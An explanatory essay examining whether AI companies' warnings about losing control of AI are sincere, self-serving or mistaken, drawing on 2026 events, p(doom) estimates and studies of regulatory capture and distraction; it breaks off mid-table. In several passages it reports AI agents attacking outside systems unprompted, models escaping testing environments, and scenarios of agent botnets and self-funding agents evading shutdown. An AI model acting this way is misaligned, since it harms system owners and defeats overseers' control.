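# Are AI companies' warnings about losing control of AI hype? A comparison with nuclear power, aviation and medicine

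## The warnings, and what it means to call them hype

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. The heads of all three have signed a public statement that AI carries a risk of human extinction, and much of the worry is about people losing control of AI systems. Critics call such warnings hype. They say the companies are advertising their products as powerful enough to frighten their own makers, or seeking rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Others think the companies believe their own warnings, though some of these people think the warnings are wrong.

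### The episode of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that he accused both firms of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors.

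Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from current models was low, which City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported but much of the coverage left out. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed leaving enough time for safety work and for outsiders to check it, but not halting training.

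Many people took the warnings seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. People who work in public relations saw a blunder, and ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* argued that Coxon had done Anthropic less harm than the colleagues who agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If this was marketing, it was risky, because David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, responded by demanding a pause in the sale until someone had investigated Coxon's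 claims.

Coxon had little to gain from a higher Anthropic share price. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to get ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the post contained no documents and no specific examples of wrongdoing. That complaint is fair. Coxon was in a good position to report what AI researchers believe, but he offered almost nothing to help outsiders judge whether they are right.

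The size of a warning's audience doesn't show whether the warning is true. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he published a post that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, calls nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million. Lichtenberg attributes the gap partly to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in between, and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one.

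### Loss of control, and how it differs from misuse

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Official definitions differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not require the loss to be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a scale with three levels. The lowest, "deviation", causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human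 extinction. They warn that without such a scale, people will raise alarms over minor failures, which will lead others to doubt warnings about serious ones.

Amodei's September essay describes a scenario in which a company gives a task to a swarm of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out actions on computers by themselves. To do it, the agents break into machines outside the task, as OpenAI's agents did that summer, but with much more skill. They combine the hijacked machines into a persistent botnet, a network of computers under one hidden controller. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody in the scenario wants this to happen. On Apollo's scale it would probably count as bounded, far short of the extinction Hubinger was talking about, and a reader could accept either prediction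 without accepting the other.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a further step in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money and buy their own computing power, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Cutting off such an agent's funds or account would no longer stop it.

Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person wants the harm and an AI system helps to bring it about. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which hackers used Anthropic's AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic thought the hackers were very likely working for the Chinese state. The system was serving its operator, and the remedy was to stop the operator. In loss of control the problem is in the system itself, which is why so much of the debate is about misalignment, a mismatch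 between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The distinction between misuse and loss of control may blur, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects in *An Alien Mind* that an agent trained to do harm will tend to go beyond what its operator intended.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three requirements for loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. According to Veiga's summary, the report's view is that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible.

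### Developers' warnings since 2015

The fear of losing control of AI is older than the AI industry. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Sam Altman was one of the earlier people behind today's AI companies to voice the fear. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine could wipe people out through indifference rather than malevolence, in pursuit of some other goal, because most goals could use resources that people are using.

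In June 2015, Altman told an interviewer that AI would probably bring about the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). He had no AI model to advertise at the time, so it is hard to read the 2015 warnings as product marketing. He did have some stake in the field, though, since he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and said he had just invested in a company doing AI safety research.

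The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field. The statement did not ask its signatories to do anything, whereas an open letter that March had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and no executive of a major AI company had backed it. On the day the statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeated its columnist Brian Merchant's view that, for a man in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing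 strategy.

In 2026 the warnings grew longer and began to include dates. In January Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of civilisation-level damage unless governments and companies acted fast. In June Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its competitors joined in, and OpenAI predicted that recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) pointed out that both companies had just filed initial paperwork to sell shares. Then, two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

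### What a p(doom) figure is

Hubinger's 10% is an example of what AI researchers call "p(doom)", a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Hinton between 10% and 20%. Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

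These estimates are judgements rather than calculations. An engineer can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves and the ways those failures combine. For superintelligence, there are no comparable failure rates and no record of past accidents. Hinton says anyone who offers such a number, presumably including himself, is making "a wild guess".

The figures measure different things. Hubinger's is the chance of extinction within ten years. Amodei's 25%, which he gave in 2025, is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which includes much besides extinction. One person could consistently hold both views. So a p(doom) figure is decent evidence of how worried someone is, but weak evidence of how worried anyone else should be. This does not mean the danger is small, since a critic who puts the figure near zero is also guessing.

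### Three accusations in one word

Calling a warning hype can mean that the speaker does not believe it, that it benefits the speaker, or that it is false or exaggerated. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence. What speakers say in private and what they give up are evidence of whether they believe the warning. The warning benefits them if they gain sales, investment or favorable regulation from the fear it causes. Its truth depends on the AI systems, and evidence about the speaker's motives cannot settle it.

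A warning can be true even if it serves the speaker's interests. In June 2026, the month of the share filings, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that serious risks from AI acting autonomously "may not be far behind" those already visible in cybersecurity. The essay also described Anthropic's technology as a matter of "global and national strategic consequence" and promoted a law that Anthropic had drafted, which gave sceptics good reason to discount the warning. In July, however, first OpenAI and then Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). These incidents bear out the modest part of the warning but don't test the part about threats to humanity.

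A sincere warning can be false. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway recursive self-improvement. Newport tells the story from memory and doesn't name the engineer, so it is only an anecdote, but there is no reason to think the engineer was pretending. Three years later, OpenAI was still forecasting the event for 2028.

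Critics often question the companies' motives and the danger itself without separating the two. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry, has called the companies' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing", which is a claim about motive. He has also said that he knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, which is a claim about the world and would matter just as much whatever the motives of Anthropic's executives.

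Four views of the warnings follow from the different ways of answering these questions:

- The warnings are self-serving. Sacks, for instance, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors.
- They are sincere, and the people who make them are frightened by what they see in their own laboratories.
- They are sincere but mistaken, which is Newport's position: he takes Anthropic's researchers at their word and denies that agents built on today's language models can, on their own, become superintelligent.
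- They are too mild. Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit to more fear in private, and Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

### Why compare nuclear power, aviation and medicine

AI companies make these comparisons themselves. In his June essay, Amodei says the best analogy for AI at present is to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which are useful but can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft, and thinks later systems may be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Since 2023, OpenAI has called for an international body modeled on the United Nations'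 nuclear watchdog. Outsiders also use such comparisons to criticize the companies. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

A better reason than familiarity for comparing AI with these industries is that reactor builders, aircraft makers and drug companies all sell something that the public wants and that can kill. They also usually learn of a hazard before anyone outside does, so regulators and customers have to decide how far to believe a firm with a financial stake in the answer. People outside the AI companies are in the same position today. But the older industries, unlike AI, have had decades in which the dangers became clear, so anyone can now compare what the firms said about them with what they turned out to be.

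## The case that the warnings serve the companies

People who agree about little else have accused AI companies of profiting from their own warnings. They include AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making; the writer Richard Seymour in the socialist magazine Jacobin; and the journalist Thomas Germain at the BBC. The New Republic, on the American left, published an article titled *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. David Sacks made a version of the accusation in 2025, while he was working in the White House. Altman has made it against Anthropic, although he has given similar warnings himself.

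*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways a company might benefit from talk of existential risk. Such talk makes the company's technology sound powerful, which helps with publicity, investment and recruitment. It encourages red tape that large companies can afford and small ones can't. It also draws attention away from present problems such as copyright and surveillance, and gives executives a leading part in deciding what to do about AI. The paper doesn't measure any of these benefits.

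### Danger as a sign of power

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, gives the simplest version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Companies that hope to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations have to persuade investors that their technology is the most powerful in history, and a threat of extinction makes it sound that powerful. Serazio considers the warnings from Coxon and Amodei part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and he accepts that the risks can be real.

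Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a similar argument about critics of technology in 2021, when he introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that both depends on the hype around a technology and feeds it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, illustrates the idea with "emotion AI", software that supposedly reads people's feelings. A critic who warns that such software will manipulate the emotions of whole populations assumes that it works. The warning therefore supports the makers' claims and can help them sell the software for other uses, such as hiring.

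Others soon applied the word "criti-hype" to warnings of AI catastrophe. Vinsel discussed it on a Vice podcast that introduced fears of murderous AI as something people say "when they're selling something". UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* used it to criticise the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and argued that the letter inflated a "text generator" into a threat to civilisation.

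An accusation of criti-hype holds only if the technology is too weak to do what the critic fears. If it can, the critic is just describing it. It was easier to dismiss AI as a text generator in 2023 than it has been since the break-outs of July 2026.

Altman made a similar argument against a competitor in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos to a small group of organisations and warned about its cybersecurity abilities. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. Altman presumably knows a lot about how AI companies market themselves, but he had an obvious reason to disparage Anthropic.

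His example suits the argument unusually well. Skill at breaking into computers is dangerous and valuable for the same reason, since defenders need it as much as attackers do. A warning about loss of control is different because customers want a capable system that does what they tell it to. The warning implies that the system is powerful, but also that its makers may be unable to control it. An aircraft maker would not expect to sell more planes by announcing that its planes might not respond to the pilot. Investors could still find the warning attractive, because they are paying for what the technology may become and might assume that somebody will solve the control problem in time.

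There is little evidence on whether the warnings increase hype or investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, write that there is "no evidence" that talk of existential risk has done either. Funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, as the warnings multiplied, but they offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money, which then gave people more to worry about. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party. It also cites no study that looked for an effect on investment and found none, so the question remains open.

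*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether warnings make AI seem more powerful, though its experiments were designed for another purpose. People who read headlines about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. So talk of danger does make AI seem more powerful, at least as a danger, but this doesn't show that people would pay more for a chatbot or for shares in the company that makes it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in one experiment how powerful they thought AI was, but the paper's main text doesn't give the result.

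The evidence on recruitment is even weaker. Bristow and colleagues plausibly suggest that existential risk makes the work sound important and prestigious. But this attracts only people who take the warning seriously, so a company that recruited this way would end up with many sincerely worried employees. Some of them would later leave and voice their worries publicly, as Coxon did.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

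*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, gives the standard account of how a company can gain from regulation of its own industry. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the law because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want it because it shuts down their legal competitors once a week. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that businesses often want protection from competition, and that a well-designed rule can provide it while the public believes the rule exists only for the public's benefit.

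Forty years later Yandle applied the theory to Altman, who in May 2023 had asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licences. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle says that Altman's appeal to the survival of a nation or its way of life supplies the Baptist half. The bootlegger half is the head start OpenAI could gain by helping to set the standards for everyone else. Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation as well. Yandle doesn't claim to know Altman's motives, and allows that the appeal "may well be altruistic". Altman may have had both reasons himself, whereas in the Sunday closing story they belong to two separate groups that want the same law.

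The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains why the leading AI companies might want protection from competition now. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind, and prices for generative AI have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023 after adjustment for quality. Complying with a complicated rule costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. R Street thinks many safety campaigners are "undoubtedly sincere" and the industry's motives need not be cynical either, but it argues that such rules hurt small companies whatever the motives behind them. R Street itself prefers private standards to government rules, and its argument is useful to anyone who opposes such rules.

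Sacks made the accusation far more bluntly. Replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark on 14 October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the accusation, and the technology investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with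 Trump administration*). Sacks had an interest of his own, since he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists make their money from start-ups.

The "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory explains Altman's proposal for licences much better than it explains California's bill SB 1047. A licence that every developer must obtain would protect the companies that can most easily afford to comply. SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026), would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable. It focused on the largest models, so it would have burdened the leading companies first. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, one of his objections was that it overlooked the risks from smaller models. What companies lobby for in private is better evidence of their aims than what they praise in public.

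In his best-known remark on the subject, President Trump claimed that the warnings are false, which is a different accusation from saying that they serve the companies. On 14 September 2026 he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a hoax, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology and its data centres. If he is right about the conspiracy, the warnings hurt the AI industry rather than promote it.

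### A new kind of corporate defence

AlgorithmWatch makes the case by comparing AI with other industries. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives in December 1953. They feared that new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries later copied their claim that "more research is needed." Experts for Meta and YouTube used the same approach in court in March 2026, arguing that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

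AI executives announce that their own products could one day wipe out civilisation, which Kayser-Bril calls "radically new". He writes that even the nuclear industry "never attempted such a trick" and always played down either the risk of a catastrophe or its size.

He thinks the AI companies gained a great deal from it. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of public information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Talk of a future catastrophe made those problems look small and made it seem that only the makers of AI could control it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and some months afterwards she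 pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

The order of events is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Von der Leyen could have had other reasons to want a weaker law, such as worries about European competitiveness, and Kayser-Bril doesn't show that the warnings changed her mind. He also sees duplicity in the pause letter of March 2023, because none of the executives who signed it, including Elon Musk, then paused. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign the letter, so it is little evidence of duplicity on their part.

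Kayser-Bril's comparison with older industries can also support the opposite conclusion. If makers of dangerous products have nearly always denied the danger, they probably did so because admitting it would have cost them money. AI companies that admit to a danger may have discovered that doing so is profitable, as Kayser-Bril believes, or they may be losing money by it. Even if he is right that the nuclear industry always minimised its risks, that history is compatible with both explanations.

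The two strategies are also compatible. Cigarette companies cast doubt on harm from a product they were already selling, while the most alarming AI warnings are about systems that don't exist yet. An AI company could easily warn about a future superintelligence and also dispute evidence that the chatbot it sells today causes harm.

That possibility also helps resolve a disagreement among the critics. Kayser-Bril believes the warnings helped weaken regulation, while Sacks believes they produced too much of it. Bristow and colleagues describe how a company could ask for rules on systems that might cause extinction, and so appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on the "lesser" technologies that make up its current business.

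### Testing the distraction argument

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms became prominent in June 2023 through an editorial in the journal Nature. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its advice to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Swoboda and colleagues turn the claim into a formal argument so that they can examine each step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

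- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposed laws on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the paper examines whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

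They find most of the links weak. Technology executives dominated policy debates long before anyone worried about rogue AI, and in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, executives typically used their position to minimise risks. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did in early 2024 when it took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted everyone to discuss danger. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems.

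On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues point out that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. They concede that there can be some trade-off, since removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. They still judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported". Their evidence is a handful of cases, mostly American, and it doesn't answer Kayser-Bril's complaint about the European AI Act.

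Bareis and colleagues come closer to Kayser-Bril's view. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such speculation hinders the regulation of present harms. However, a study of the assumptions in academic papers can't show how regulators divide their time.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT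 rewrite real headlines as the New York Times would write them.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, the extinction headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change in the average rating, with the p-value in brackets, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the headlines had no effect.

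| What people rated after extinction headlines | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

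Only one of these results favours the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In that experiment, people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. The experiments provide no evidence about the attention of legislators, which is what most concerned Kayser-Bril and the editors of Nature.

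Critics could also argue that extinction is a fairly safe subject for a company that wants to avoid public pressure, even if the warnings don't distract anyone from other problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve the public in AI governance, report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that public concern rises more when the message is about nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. But that research came out before the public response to Coxon's warning.

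### The makers as the people to manage the risk

The remaining benefit to the companies is authority. Bristow and colleagues say critics hear the warnings as a message that regulators should be terrified and that "only we can help you". In 2023 President Biden told the heads of AI companies, including Microsoft and Google, that he hoped they could "enlighten us" about how to protect society. UMBAU's essay called it undemocratic and absurd to ask the owners of a technology to solve a problem they had helped to create. Altman has suggested, in a hint at his competitors, that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group.

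Swoboda and colleagues point out, however, that alongside executives, many academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 extinction statement, and most of these other signatories would gain nothing from leaving AI to the companies. Getting from "this technology could kill everyone" to "we should be the ones to build it" also requires assuming that somebody will build it whatever governments do, so that careful developers are the best anyone can hope for. People who reject that assumption can take the warning as a reason to stop the companies, as Sanders did.

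## The case that the warnings are sincere and, if anything, too mild

People who think the warnings are sincere believe that those who give them are more worried in private than in public, whereas a sales pitch would probably involve the reverse. They argue that the founders of AI companies voiced the fear before they had anything to sell, and that insiders say the same things when no customer is listening. Most of the large technology companies play the risk down, even though they stand to gain a great deal from AI. The last argument is that some of the people who gave the warnings grew quieter as their companies grew richer, which would be unlikely if they were running a scare campaign. That argument fitted the facts well in 2024, but it fits them badly now.

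### Early fears and private conversations

Altman's emails from 2015 are better evidence of his sincerity than his public remarks that year. Shin (2023), writing in Fortune, thought Altman was at least partly joking when he said publicly that AI would end the world but produce great companies first. Altman had no reason to expect that Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI would make the emails public. In May 2015 he told Musk that he had been thinking a lot about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and that the answer was almost certainly no. A month later he proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI, in which safety would be "a first-class requirement".

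However, Altman had a possible backer in Musk, who had already compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. A founder who wanted Musk's money had good reason to sound worried.

Later emails show a somewhat different fear, that a person would control AI rather than that nobody would. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders of OpenAI, objected that the structure under discussion could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The founders clearly expected it to be enormously powerful. Altman returned to the same worry in August 2026, when he warned of a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI, according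 to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

Journalists who talk to AI researchers mostly come away convinced that the fear is real. In late 2023 the journalist Garrison Lovely asked an employee of one of the leading companies whether its founders took existential risk seriously. The employee, who had discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", said the concern was usually genuine. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded "increasingly spooked" in conversations over several months. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

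Fear is more common at some AI companies than at others. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well, according to TechSpot. Still, the worry is shared by far more than a few people who resigned. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders signed it.

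All this is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but poor evidence of danger. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, where they work alongside colleagues who expect the same, so a thousand signatures from them are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions.

### The technology companies that play the risk down

In December 2024 Lovely published a review of what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction from AI. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. He reasoned that if warnings of doom were good for AI business, these executives should have been giving them. He found that Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

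The others were dismissive or silent. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) answered "more hysterical" when asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. When Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction, he called for regulation but did not address extinction itself. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology and that it was no different from how a microwave works. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large AI models, and its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years.

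There were partial exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Sundar Pichai of Google told CBS that one downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it.

Lovely also repeats a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* that is stronger evidence than any of the public statements. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He evidently thought that talk of dangerous AI was bad for business.

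The survey refutes the idea that the technology industry as a whole invented the danger. It's less effective against the narrower accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic profit from fear of it. Spreading fear could be a bad strategy for Microsoft and Amazon, which had huge, profitable businesses to protect from frightened legislators, but a good one for a young company with little revenue that had to persuade investors it was building something unprecedented.

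There is some evidence that fear isn't a good sales strategy for AI companies either. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent staff a strategy memo, which Platformer quoted. She accused Anthropic of relying on "fear, restriction" and a belief that a small elite should control AI, and wrote that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". Dresser was criticising a competitor, but she was responsible for OpenAI's sales and apparently did not think fear would increase them. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), published in June, relayed a claim by Newport that investors had privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers. This is weaker evidence, because it is second-hand and appeared on a marketing firm's website. The article itself argued that fear had sold very well until companies needed cautious corporate buyers.

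### What the largest companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider group of companies. The researchers took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model picked out passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, such as discrimination or misalignment, and people checked every classification. To estimate figures for the whole top 1,000, the researchers counted each randomly drawn company nine times, since each stood for nine companies of similar rank.

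An estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). Among the top 100, the figure was 32%. Companies mostly named familiar problems, and hardly any mentioned the risks closest to loss of control.

| Risk | Top 100 companies that acknowledged it | Estimate for the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
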